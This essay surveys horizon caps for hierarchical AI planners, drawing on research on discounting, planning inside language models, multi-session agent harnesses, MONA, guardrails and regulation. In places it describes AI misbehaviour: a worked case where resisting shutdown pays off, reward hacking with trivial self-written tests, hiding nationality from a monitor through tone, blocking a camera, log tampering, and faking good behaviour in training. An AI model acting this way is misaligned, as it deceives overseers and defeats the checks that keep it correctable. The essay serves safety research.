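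An agent that builds its own options can add a level above the one its designers capped. Silver and Ciosek's method makes this easy because the planner can combine an option model with itself. The investor could start with a model of waiting for one step and double it five times to get a model of waiting for 32 steps. The plan "invest, then wait" would then take two decisions and include the payment. Sutton's OaK design would keep creating options as long as it runs, so later options could be longer than any it had on the first day.

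Designers could freeze the set of options before the agent starts work. Or they could give every option a maximum duration, add the durations when the agent combines options, and reject any combination whose total exceeds a set limit. Freezing the options would end the open-ended learning that OaK is meant for, while a duration limit would still allow new short options. Either rule could exclude the long options that made the Tower of Hanoi tractable. Neither rule covers levels that might form inside a trained network without anyone designing them.

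### A sliding window or a fixed deadline?

The investor's 20-step window moves forward with the agent, but a planner could instead have a fixed deadline. If the deadline is step 1,000 and the planner considers everything up to it, the investment is worth making until step 970 and not afterwards. A fixed deadline allows long plans early on and shortens them as it approaches, whereas a sliding window always limits how far ahead the agent looks.

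A sliding window can make an agent contradict its own plans. Suppose the investor's window is widened to 40 steps, so that it includes the payment, and the payment grows by 0.1 for every step the investor waits. The best plan is then to invest as late as the window allows, about ten steps from now. At the next step, the window has moved forward by one, so the investor postpones again, and it never invests. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a similar example in which an agent with a two-step window puts off a growing reward forever and earns nothing.

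They also prove which ways of weighting the future avoid this. An agent keeps to its plans in every environment only if its weights on future steps at any later time equal its original weights multiplied by a constant. The 20-step window fails this test. At the start, step 15 has weight 1 and step 25 has weight 0, but ten steps later both have weight 1, and no constant multiplied by 0 gives 1. A fixed deadline passes because its weights never change. Among rules that slide forward with the agent, only a constant discount factor passes. It has no cut-off, so a sliding rule cannot combine a hard limit with consistent plans.

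Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues produced this kind of delay in a simulated planner that knew its environment exactly (*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, 2017). At every step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000 by choosing the other action six times in a row. They tried hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by a number that grows steadily with the delay. At one setting, the agent planned at each of the 200 steps to take the 4 now and start the long sequence next, so it kept putting the sequence off. It collected 792 points, while a far-sighted agent collected 33,000.

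Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that expects to become short-sighted may gain by giving up some reward now to commit itself to a policy, which raises a further safety concern. For instance, the investor could arrange for a bank to invest on its behalf in ten steps' time. Ordinary receding-horizon planners would have no reason to do this, because they calculate as if they will carry out the whole plan, but a planner that modelled its own replanning might.

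A fixed deadline avoids these reversals but creates other incentives near the end. Grüne (2021), in *Dissipativity and optimal control*, describes an investor who decides in each period how much money to reinvest and spend. Under the best plan, the investor keeps the investment near 2.23 for most of the time and then spends everything before the end, because leftover money is worth nothing.

Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, give a similar result for a fishery. With their numbers, the best policy keeps the fish density at 2.75 and the fishing rate at 2.25. Near the end it raises the rate to the maximum of 5, because fish left over have no value in the plan. A robot with a fixed deadline might likewise skip maintenance or run its battery flat.

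A nearby end can also encourage risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that have to stop when their budget runs out. Short horizons can make them seek risks, while long ones make them neutral or cautious. In one of its examples, the agent chooses the risky action with a horizon of 100 steps but not with one of 200. An agent with a fixed deadline could therefore start out careful and become reckless as its remaining horizon shrinks, and an agent with a short sliding window could be reckless all the time.

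A terminal value would stop the fishery from emptying the sea, but it would also bring back concern for what happens after the deadline. A condition on the final state may work better. Faulwasser and Grüne attribute the change in behaviour at the end of the plan to a mismatch between the best steady state and the end conditions. Requiring the plan to finish with a fish density of 2.75 removes the mismatch. People can read and set this number, whereas the horizon of a learned value is hidden in a network. But the designers have to know in advance what the agent should leave behind.

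A controller with a sliding window carries out only the first steps of each plan before replanning, so it never reaches the plan's end. *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (2026) calculates how open a society should stay during an epidemic, using plans of 30 to 120 steps. The plans become greedy near their ends, but their first steps hardly change with plan length once it exceeds about 35 steps, so the controller never carries out the greedy part. Faulwasser and Grüne report that, under suitable conditions, replanning over a short window gives approximately the best long-run behaviour. This helps in managing the fishery, but it also means that in such problems the cap hardly restricts what the agent achieves in the long run.

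Deadlines are often not fixed. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* observes that how long people let a system run often depends on how well it appears to perform. If reward earned during an extension counts toward the agent's objective, the agent has a reason to look good just before people decide whether to extend the run. Designers can avoid this by giving no weight to anything after the original deadline, even if they later extend the run.

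### What would show that a cap holds

Testers could offer the whole system a series of investments, varying the delay and the size of the payment. With a hard cap of 20 steps, the agent should accept profitable offers that pay within 20 steps and refuse the rest, whatever their size. With a discount of γ = 0.99, the longest delay the agent accepts would increase with the size of the payment. For a cost of 1, it would accept a payment of 10 up to 229 steps away and a payment of 1,000 up to 687 steps away. This pattern would show that the agent discounts later rewards but has no cut-off.

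Each offer should expire immediately, because otherwise an agent that always postpones would look like one with no interest in the payment. The testers should also remove the cap and check that the same agent then accepts the long investments. If it doesn't, it may be unable to plan them, and its refusals are weak evidence about the cap. The test has to include the trained values, options, memory and any process that continues to train the system.

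*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports a test of this kind on single-level learners. The learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the reward at the next step by 1. The researchers set γ to 0, so only the current reward should count and the learner should never cooperate.

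A standard learner passed the test. Population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, changed the result. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the discount factor γ was still 0. A learner that cooperates tends to have cooperated at the previous step as well, so it scores higher and gets copied. Q-learning failed even without population-based training. In three of five runs it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time, because it usually repeated its last move and so came to associate cooperation with good rewards. Checking the discount factor in the code would not have revealed these failures, since it was 0 in every case.

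The researchers fixed this by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that any later reward a learner set up went to a different learner. Cooperation fell nearly to the standard learner's level, except in small populations with very frequent copying, where it still reached 20% in one setting. The fix did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. It would also break any task in which an agent has to stay with its own work.

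These learners had no planner and no hierarchy, but designers apply a weaker form of the same selection when they choose among capped hierarchical planners by total reward over long episodes. This could favour networks that carry long-range aims past the cap. The main experiments with HWM and H-JEPA measure how often the planner reaches its goal, which doesn't show whether this has happened. The investment test would be fairly easy to add to H-JEPA's simulated environments.

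Even a well-run test can be hard to interpret. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post on short-sighted agents, imagines a button that gives +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it, but the post lists reasons it might not. The agent might reason that its earlier selves decide as it does, so if it refrains, they probably did too, and it avoids the −10. It might also be unsure what time it is. If the button instead harms only agents after step 1,000, an agent that sees more than a 10% chance of being one of them expects to lose more than it gains by pressing. Or the agent might have learned a different goal, such as leaving buttons alone.

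The first of these resembles what happened to the Q-learner, although the Q-learner did no such reasoning and had only a correlation in its data to learn from. A commenter on the post cites Krueger and colleagues' results and doubts that rewarding short-sighted behaviour can reliably produce a short-sighted agent. The commenter would prefer training based on how the agent reaches its decisions, but says researchers first need to better understand what short-sightedness would look like inside an agent.

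## Can a longer-range level appear where none was designed?

A cap applies to the level that the designers labelled the top. But a network trained to choose one step at a time may learn to prepare for much later steps, and users of a capped model can put another planner above it.

Language models are the best-known case of one-step training. They write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their basic training scores them only on predicting the next one. In a forum discussion of GPT-3, an early large language model, one participant argued that this objective doesn't keep the network from thinking further ahead, because working out where a sentence is going helps to predict its next word. Another replied that GPT-3 had no reason to make a worse prediction now in order to make later ones easier. That participant suggested testing this by inserting long runs of a nonsense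 word at random places in the training text, then checking whether the model predicts the word more often than its frequency warrants. A model that accepted worse predictions for easier ones later might do so, because starting a run would make the following words easy to predict.

The first participant agreed that the training process doesn't reward such trades by itself, but thought the data might still teach them, because people plan when they write. A clearer example would be a network trained to predict the moves of a chess program that searches ahead.

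### Subgoals inside a next-action predictor

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) studied a similar case with simulated agents. They recorded expert agents visiting coloured cells in a set order while avoiding walls. In the grid-world version, each subgoal is one of four pairs of colours visited one after the other, and each training task chains three subgoals. In the other version, a simulated ant walks to the cells, and each colour is a subgoal. The researchers trained networks on the agents' observations and actions, without rewards, subgoal labels or task descriptions. The networks learned to predict the next action, with an additional objective of predicting the next observation.

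The researchers first used a *linear probe*, which reads only a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. In the grid world, the probe identified the agent's current subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four subgoals. The probe also assigned more probability to the right subgoal as the agent's movements revealed where it was heading.

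A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also intervened. For each subgoal they trained a matrix U, called a linear controller, and inserted it between two layers of the frozen network:

e ← e + U e,

where e is the vector of activations at that point. Training adjusted U until the network predicted the actions of agents heading for that subgoal. The researchers then switched the controllers on in the right order for new tasks, which were longer and combined the subgoals in unfamiliar ways. The network completed these tasks at a high rate. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, which suggests that the later layers turn a subgoal into individual actions, as the lower level of a hierarchy does.

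In that experiment, people chose the subgoals and the moments to switch. The next step was a *metacontroller*, a second network that had to discover both from unlabelled recordings. It reads a whole recording, including what happens later, and at each step t proposes a code z̃_t of eight numbers. A gate β_t between 0 and 1 then sets how much of the proposal to adopt:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_(t−1).

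At β_t = 0 the old code stays, and at β_t = 1 the new one replaces it. Another network turns z_t into a controller matrix. The training objective rewards accurate predictions of the next action and penalises codes that stray from a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information about the future the codes can carry. The objective doesn't penalise frequent switching, but the gate still learned to work like an option's termination condition, staying near 0 most of the time and jumping to about 1 when the agent in the recording changed subgoal.

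This happened only when the base network was already trained and frozen. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and never again. They conclude that the base network's own training had built the subgoal representation that the metacontroller later found.

The codes also had some effect in new situations. Forcing the code for "go to blue" at step 30 raised the ant's success at reaching its target from 23% to 36%. In another test, the ant had to visit two colours in an order that never occurred in training, and the right code raised success from 10% to 24%. The gains were modest, although the codes came from a noisy sampling procedure and from other arrangements of the cells.

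### Learning in the space of subgoals

In the last experiment, the agent received a reward of 1 for completing a new sequence and nothing for partial progress. In the grid world, the agent had to visit twelve cells in order. A base network that samples its actions one at a time succeeds about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from.

*Internal reinforcement learning* leaves the base network and the gate unchanged and trains a new policy to choose the codes. The policy sees only the past and chooses again only when the gate opens. If the gate opens once per subgoal, the twelve cells require six decisions. This method reached a high success rate in both environments. Ordinary reinforcement learning, an earlier hierarchical method and the jointly trained metacontroller did not succeed within a million episodes. A version that chose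 a new code at every step started with a fairly high success rate but did not improve, so the long steps evidently helped the policy learn which choices had led to the reward. The ant's scores are relative to those of the experts, who completed only 70% of such tasks.

The base network did not become a long-range planner by itself. Kobayashi and colleagues added the higher level and trained it separately, and without it the network repeated sequences from its training data instead of trying new combinations. The probe tested only for the current subgoal, not for a plan for the whole task. They advise caution because they built the tasks out of subgoals, and they leave language models to future work.

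The result still matters for caps because adding the higher level took little extra training. The metacontroller trained on about an eighth as many examples as the base network in the grid world, and about a twenty-fifth as many for the ant. Someone inspecting the base network beforehand would have found a system with no planner that outputs one action at a time, yet it already contained most of what a lower level needs. Designers can also build a hidden higher level on purpose. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compresses a language model's written reasoning steps into latent options, so that the model can reason without writing them out.

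### Words prepared in advance

Rhyme is a convenient test of whether language models look ahead, because the last word of a line has to match a sound from the line before. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Anthropic, which makes Claude, says its researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls that strategy improvisation, as opposed to planning, in which a representation of the final word is active early and influences the words before it.

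The Anthropic researchers found signs of planning. Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the earlier words of the line as well as its ending. When the researchers injected the representation of "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

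Results for openly available models are weaker. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. An internal representation must cause the model to write a particular later word, and it must also cause the model to write a context that suits that word. Predicting later words with a probe doesn't show that either condition is met. For example, a probe could predict many future terms from a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which needs no planning.

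They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the word after it is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, so the planned word did influence the choice of article, though this is only one word ahead. In rhyming couplets, steering the larger models towards a different rhyme worked about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of up to 60%. But the words before the new rhyme did not lead up to it any better than the original line had.

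*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can detect information in a model's state that has little effect on its output. In the largest models of three families, including one with 70 billion parameters, a probe could detect the coming rhyme from the network's state at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in every other model, because those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

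*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so researchers do not yet agree on how common planning is. They may disagree partly about where the relevant information is located, since the paper's steering experiments also found it mostly at the last word of the first line.

There is even less evidence that models plan internally beyond a single line. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models while they wrote out their reasoning. In one task, the models had to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe's accuracy on the final answer stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier tasks, early states contained a rough hint of the answer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching.

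Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested a longer span. They had four models write 2,000 stories and could predict the type of event at least four events ahead from the models' internal states. These predictions were better than ones made from the story text alone for the next event, but not for later ones. The longer-range signal may therefore reflect what anyone could guess from the story so far. Steering one of the models towards social events changed how many appeared in its stories, but the same method failed on another model.

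The distance also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information is shared between a model's states before it starts writing and its later states. This shared information extended further in path-finding than in simple grammar, and the models kept information about correct routes that they did not take. *Before the Choice* (2026) cautions against reading too much into such signals. A model may have worked out where each route leads, or it may only encode how the places are connected, or the measuring tool may have learned to reconstruct the routes.

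The intervention experiments therefore support planning over about one line of verse. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average. A plan for a project would span far more text, but the models tested are smaller or older than the leading ones of late 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that training matters. In next-token training, the model always receives the correct earlier words, even if it would have chosen wrong ones, so training penalizes it little for failing to plan. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, which may favor planning more strongly. Companies now train the leading models heavily in this way. Anyone relying on the one-token objective as a cap would need to test the model in use.

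### Levels built from agents and files

People can also add a longer-range level in plain text. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and a large software project soon exceeds it. Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, says that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Its engineers solve this with a *harness*, a program that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools and files. A model run this way is usually called an agent.

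In one of Anthropic's earlier harnesses, a first agent turned a request, such as one for a copy of the messaging program Slack, into a list of features, and later sessions worked through the list. The project carried over between sessions through the feature list, a progress file, a code repository, a start-up script, and a record of which features passed their tests (AI Engineer, 2026).

Anthropic has since described a harness with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds the program, and an evaluator tests it and reports faults. When the developer asked for a tool for making retro video games, the planner specified 16 features and divided the work into ten sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. These agreements serve as subgoals, and the one for the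 third sprint had 27 criteria. The developer told the planner to leave out technical detail because an early mistake would spread through everything built on it.

InfoQ (2026) reports that runs of a related design system took up to four hours, with five to fifteen rounds of feedback. The game maker cost over 20 times as much as a version built by a single agent, but only the game maker's games could be played.

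Newer models needed less of this structure. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the harness had to clear the context window regularly and start a fresh agent with hand-over notes. With Opus 4.5, one continuous session was enough, because the software summarised older material. With Opus 4.6, the developer also removed the sprints but kept the planner, because the generator built programs with fewer features without it. As in Director, the lower level had taken over part of the work, so the number of agents or sessions is a poor guide to how far ahead the whole system plans.

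### Why a limit on each episode is not enough

Suppose every agent must stop after an hour, and its objective counts only what happens within that hour. The harness can still run a ten-hour project as ten one-hour sprints, and it can start as many sprints as the plan requires. The planner's own episode can be even shorter, because writing "in March, renew the contract" takes no longer than writing "now open the file". Ten minutes is enough to write a plan for a year.

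The agents that carry out the plan don't need to have its outcome as a goal. Each receives a task that it can finish within the hour, much like a worker in the feudal scheme. In the investment example, the first agent could invest because "invest" is the next item on the list, record the payment date in a note and stop. Another agent could later read the note and collect the payment. Neither would have to run for more than a few steps.

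Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial service designed for this kind of continuity. The service keeps a log of everything that has happened, stored outside both the context window and the harness. If a harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. One project can also use several copies of the model, which can pass their working environments to one another. A limit on one context window, or on one run of the harness, therefore doesn't limit how long the project can pursue its goal.

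To limit the whole project, a single deadline would have to cover all its sessions. The program that starts sessions could attach the original deadline to every task, pass it on whenever one agent delegates to another, and block anything from starting after it. The program would also have to control the stored files and the log.

The company that trains a model can enforce such a rule only in harnesses it runs itself. Anthropic says developers already use simple scripts to run agents in a continuous loop, and a customer can copy a progress file into a new session by hand.

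An agent that can start sessions could also add a level on its own. *Scaling Managed Agents* treats a version of this as a security risk. An attacker who tricked the model into revealing its login credentials could open new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. The service therefore keeps the credentials away from the code that the model writes and runs. The same separation could help stop an agent from extending its own episode, but it would not stop a person from starting the next one.

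## Would a capped top level make a system safer, and at what cost?

If designers close all these gaps, the same one-day deadline applies to the terminal values, the learned options, the stored notes and every session of a project. Outcomes more than a day away then have no effect on what the system does. How much safer this makes the system depends on how much harm takes longer than a day to prepare, and on who does the long-range planning instead.

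### What a short horizon takes away

Gathering resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal, which is why safety researchers expect many different systems to attempt them. But both usually take time or resources at first, and a short horizon leaves less time to make up the loss. Suppose an agent earns $100 an hour, its operators will switch it off after eight hours, and disabling the switch takes two hours of unpaid work. With a nine-hour horizon, the agent earns $800 by accepting the shutdown and $700 by resisting it. With a 24-hour horizon, accepting still earns $800, but resisting earns $2,200. Resisting earns more whenever the horizon is longer than ten hours.

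A newcomer to an AI safety forum proposed building agents on this principle. Each agent would maximise the money in a bank account until the next day, then maximise the probability of shutting itself off. The newcomer granted that an agent could do a lot of damage in a day, and might deceive people or hide copies of itself. But neither the agent nor its copies would have a reason to keep running after the deadline. The proposal would not stop another group from building an agent without a deadline.

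The main reply was that shortening the horizon does not make an agent steadily safer. If its goals are right, a long horizon is best, and a shorter one leads it to use up resources for quick gains. The agent becomes too short-sighted to do much harm only below a certain horizon, which depends on its abilities. A very capable system might do great damage within hours, so even a horizon of seconds seemed risky to the person replying. In the example, an agent that could disable the switch in one minute would gain from doing so if the deadline were just over a minute after the planned shutdown.

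A system with a short horizon also has no reason to work toward a distant opportunity, but it still has a reason to take one that arises. Another forum participant imagined a system that writes business plans by imitating human planners. Because of a flaw in training, its actual goal is to make the number in one cell of its memory as small as possible before the episode ends. It would not plan a takeover to reach that cell, because that would take longer than an episode. But its ordinary work might bring it money and influence, and if it could one day seize its own computers within a single episode, it would. A long project made of many short sessions could put a system in such a position even if it never aimed for that in any session.

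### Leaving strategy to people

Some researchers think little would be lost if people, rather than machines, planned years ahead. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that AI systems will have their main advantage in work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, but that nobody can judge a company's strategy with confidence until the company has followed it. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. A takeover by far-sighted AI would require the all-AI firm to win clearly, and they doubt that it would.

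One of Barak and Edelman's reasons is that the further ahead the future is, the harder it is for everyone to predict. Powerful weather models far outperform simple averages a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks after that. They also cite test scores from the Swedish army. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, although the executives earned three times as much. If raw reasoning power were the key to strategy, one would expect executives to score much higher.

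Their third reason concerns training. If every action has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a distant reward falls exponentially with the number of actions. If that chance is 1% per action, only about one attempt in 23,000 will avoid a dead end for 1,000 actions. This is an obstacle for flat learners, but choosing among subgoals reduces it, as Kobayashi and colleagues showed with their twelve-cell task. The essay also described reinforcement learning as having had little success outside games and other simple settings, but it was written before reinforcement learning was heavily used on language models.

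Commenters disputed the comparison with the weather. One pointed out that wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time without settling into a stable range. A hierarchical planner can predict such slow processes first and then work down to shorter timescales. Barak answered that simple rules capture most of what is predictable in the long run, and that the rest is noise. The experiments with world models can't settle this, because they cover only seconds or a few hundred time steps in small, closed environments. The Swedish scores are weak evidence too. They measure one kind of ability, and another commenter noted that some executives consistently get better results than others.

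Another objection was that long-term goals might develop in systems that people want only for short tasks. Suppose a company rewards an AI programmer for code that appears to work, and the programmer learns to hide faults by tampering with the logs. Months later the company discovers this and adds the cases to the training data as behaviour to avoid. Training might then produce a programmer that doesn't tamper, or one that tampers only when nobody will ever find out, which requires it to care about what happens months later. The commenter put the chance of a serious tampering problem at 40%, calling it a wild guess. Edelman replied that companies would have to ignore a known problem for this to happen.

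The same commenter suggested that a system with some unrelated long-term goal might behave well in training so that training doesn't change the goal. Edelman answered that this would have to happen very consistently to undermine the essay's argument, because otherwise people could use the systems that didn't do it. The commenter agreed that inconsistency would help, but doubted that people could tell which systems were doing it.

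Barak and Edelman themselves consider an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own later work. It could write a bad test now, accept a low reward for it, and collect high rewards on the later work. They think this worry is unfounded if training maximises the reward for each task separately. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since tested a very similar case.

### Foresight from an overseer

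Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase all the rewards that follow it. *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts that link. In the method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose, training adjusts each action to increase only

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person, a group or another model, but must not base the judgement on what the action actually led to.

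In the investment example, r_I is −1. An overseer who expects the payment of 10 after 30 steps could add its discounted value, 7.4, as approval, which brings the total to 6.4, so the agent invests. With a terminal value learned from experience, the agent would pursue any profitable scheme whose rewards come after the cap, including one that nobody understands, whereas the overseer's approval supports only schemes that look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under their model of the training, an agent has no incentive to influence any state or reward after the current step, though it still has an incentive to manipulate the approval.

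They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods.

In the programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received a reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, for example by giving them all the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers held back. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

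In the loan task, the model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. Its rewrites conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more warmly for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The MONA model scored about as high as is possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

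In the third task, which lasts longer, an agent on a grid gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. The agent learned this trick with a long horizon but never with a one-step horizon. When they added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the trick. A cap longer than one step can therefore be safe, provided that designers know roughly how long the shortest harmful scheme takes, which they can work out on a small grid.

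A variant of the loan task showed that the ban on using outcomes matters. The researchers based the approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten text, and the agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, this time for the copy to pick up. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers.

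The overseer can be a weak point too. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that wants to write a novel containing propaganda for AI. An overseer who reads the novel may be persuaded by it, and one who doesn't read it can't judge its effects. An overseer who rejects every action whose effects are unclear limits the agent to those with obvious and immediate benefits.

None of these experiments trained a hierarchy, and applying MONA to one would need some care. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent gets a reward or a response it can act on, and advise designers to make steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. One decision by a manager may set off thousands of primitive actions, and if that counts as one step, the overseer has to judge a whole project at once. Ordinary training towards a distant subgoal could also teach the worker tricks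 that take many steps. A system that searches with a world model would also have to stop adding up predicted rewards over a long rollout, or the search would bring back the foresight that training left out.

### Guardrails inside the planner

LeCun would let the planner look far ahead and restrict what its plans may contain. In LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, the planner minimises a task cost plus *guardrail costs*, fixed terms that penalise unsafe states. For a plan with predicted states s₁ to s_H, this amounts to minimising

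C(s_H) + G(s₁) + … + G(s_H),

where C measures the distance to the goal and G is the guardrail cost. HWM's energy, by contrast, scores only the last state. The lecture applies guardrails at every level of a hierarchy, so a trip from New York to Paris would have one set for the choice of airport and another for crossing the street. But a guardrail at the top level can protect only what that level still represents.

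In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, Vendrov sees an advantage in the explicit plans of LeCun's 2022 proposal. If people can decode the world model's states, they can check a plan for catastrophes before the system carries it out. Vendrov therefore expects safety to depend mostly on how much power deployers give the system, how long they let it plan and how well they check its plans. A very capable system might still learn to predict the checks and avoid them. Some commenters thought that decoding the states would be extremely hard, and Vendrov notes that training all the parts together could make predicting the world harder to distinguish from steering it.

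Choosing which costs the system should minimize is a problem in itself. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes examines the built-in drives that LeCun suggested in 2022, including hunger, pain, curiosity and pleasure in human company. A robot designed to avoid "hunger" would try to keep its battery charged. If people might refuse to recharge it, the robot has a reason to secure its own power supply. A cap would weaken this reason, since a robot that gives weight only to the next ten minutes has no need to secure next week's electricity. But LeCun's design includes a *critic*, a network that learns to predict future costs. The cap would have to cover the critic too, because it works as a terminal value, an estimate of costs after the plan ends.

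The friendly drives may not work as intended either. Byrnes supposes that people rate video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, and that a network learns to reproduce their ratings. The network could give a high rating to a scene in which patients strapped to beds and kept on heroin praise the robot. The robot might also discover that certain odd textures in a film raise the score. The rating network and the critic both have to judge situations unlike any in their training data, while the planner searches for whatever they rate most highly. Hi-LeWM's search exploited its world model in much the same way, though only to propose useless subgoals. A cap limits how far from familiar situations a single plan can lead, but some of these errors may occur in situations close to familiar ones.

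*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes by suggesting changes to LeCun's design. A participant in the same debate proposed updating the upper levels of the world model very slowly, with perhaps little change over five years, so that people and monitoring tools could keep up. A nearly fixed world model would also make a horizon cap easier to check, but the system would be slow to learn about anything new.

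### Regulating how far systems plan

Cohen and others went further in *Science* in 2024 and argued that developers should never build certain planners. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) summarises their case against *long-term planning agents*, which could plan over long periods far more effectively than people, and might deceive people or take them "out of the loop" to reach a goal. Cohen and others consider safety tests unreliable because such an agent might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. They would therefore prohibit any such agent trained with enough resources that it could have dangerous abilities. According to Osogami, the only specific measure they suggest is the amount of computation used in training.

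Their concept of a long-term planning agent still works for a hierarchical system if regulators apply it to the whole system, regardless of which level plans ahead. The computation threshold works less well because people can put a planner above a finished model with little or no further training, as they do with software harnesses for language models. Osogami makes the related point that a limit on training computation misses systems that do much of their reasoning after training.

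Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If there is good evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take T actions. After that it must either stop or continue under close supervision. Developers would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, the limit, their method of counting actions and their evidence. The proposal is attractive because an agent's actions are much easier to record than the state of the world.

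Whether this limit still constrains a hierarchical planner depends on which actions it counts. The five-level robot makes 20 decisions at its top level and carries out 200,000 motor commands. A limit of 1,000 would allow the whole plan if it counted top-level decisions, but only 100 seconds of it if it counted motor commands. Osogami suggests counting actions with outside effects and ignoring internal reasoning, and would let developers choose the exact definition. The regulator would have to make sure that no developer lists "run the project" as one action. The proposal partly guards against this by requiring every permitted action to be safe by itself.

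It also covers agents that pass work to one another. Osogami combines their actions into an *action graph* and limits its total size, so ten one-hour sessions would share one limit. This suits a harness with a central program that can keep count. Osogami has no solution yet for agents that happen to work towards the same result without communicating.

Even with careful counting, the limit restricts the number of actions rather than time, so "invest, wait thirty years, collect" uses only two. The limit would also need a deadline. Evidence for raising the limit is hard to gather too. With just five permitted actions, there are about 2 × 10^20 sequences of 29 actions, so nobody could test them all before allowing 30. Regulators would have to extrapolate from a small sample, and many small extensions could add up to a large one. Osogami accepts that the process would be slow and presents the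 rule as a starting point for further research.

### Shielding long actions

A *shield* restricts which actions an agent may choose, and can leave its planning horizon alone. Ordinary shields often judge only the next primitive action. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extended the idea to options. They start from a set of safety rules that gives the probability p(s, a) that action a is safe in state s. The probability that a whole option is safe is then

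P(s, o) = E[ p(s₀, a₀) × p(s₁, a₁) × … × p(s_(k−1), a_(k−1)) ],

averaged over the ways the option may unfold, where k is its random duration. An option with ten actions that are each 99% safe is about 90% safe, and one with 100 such actions is only 37% safe.

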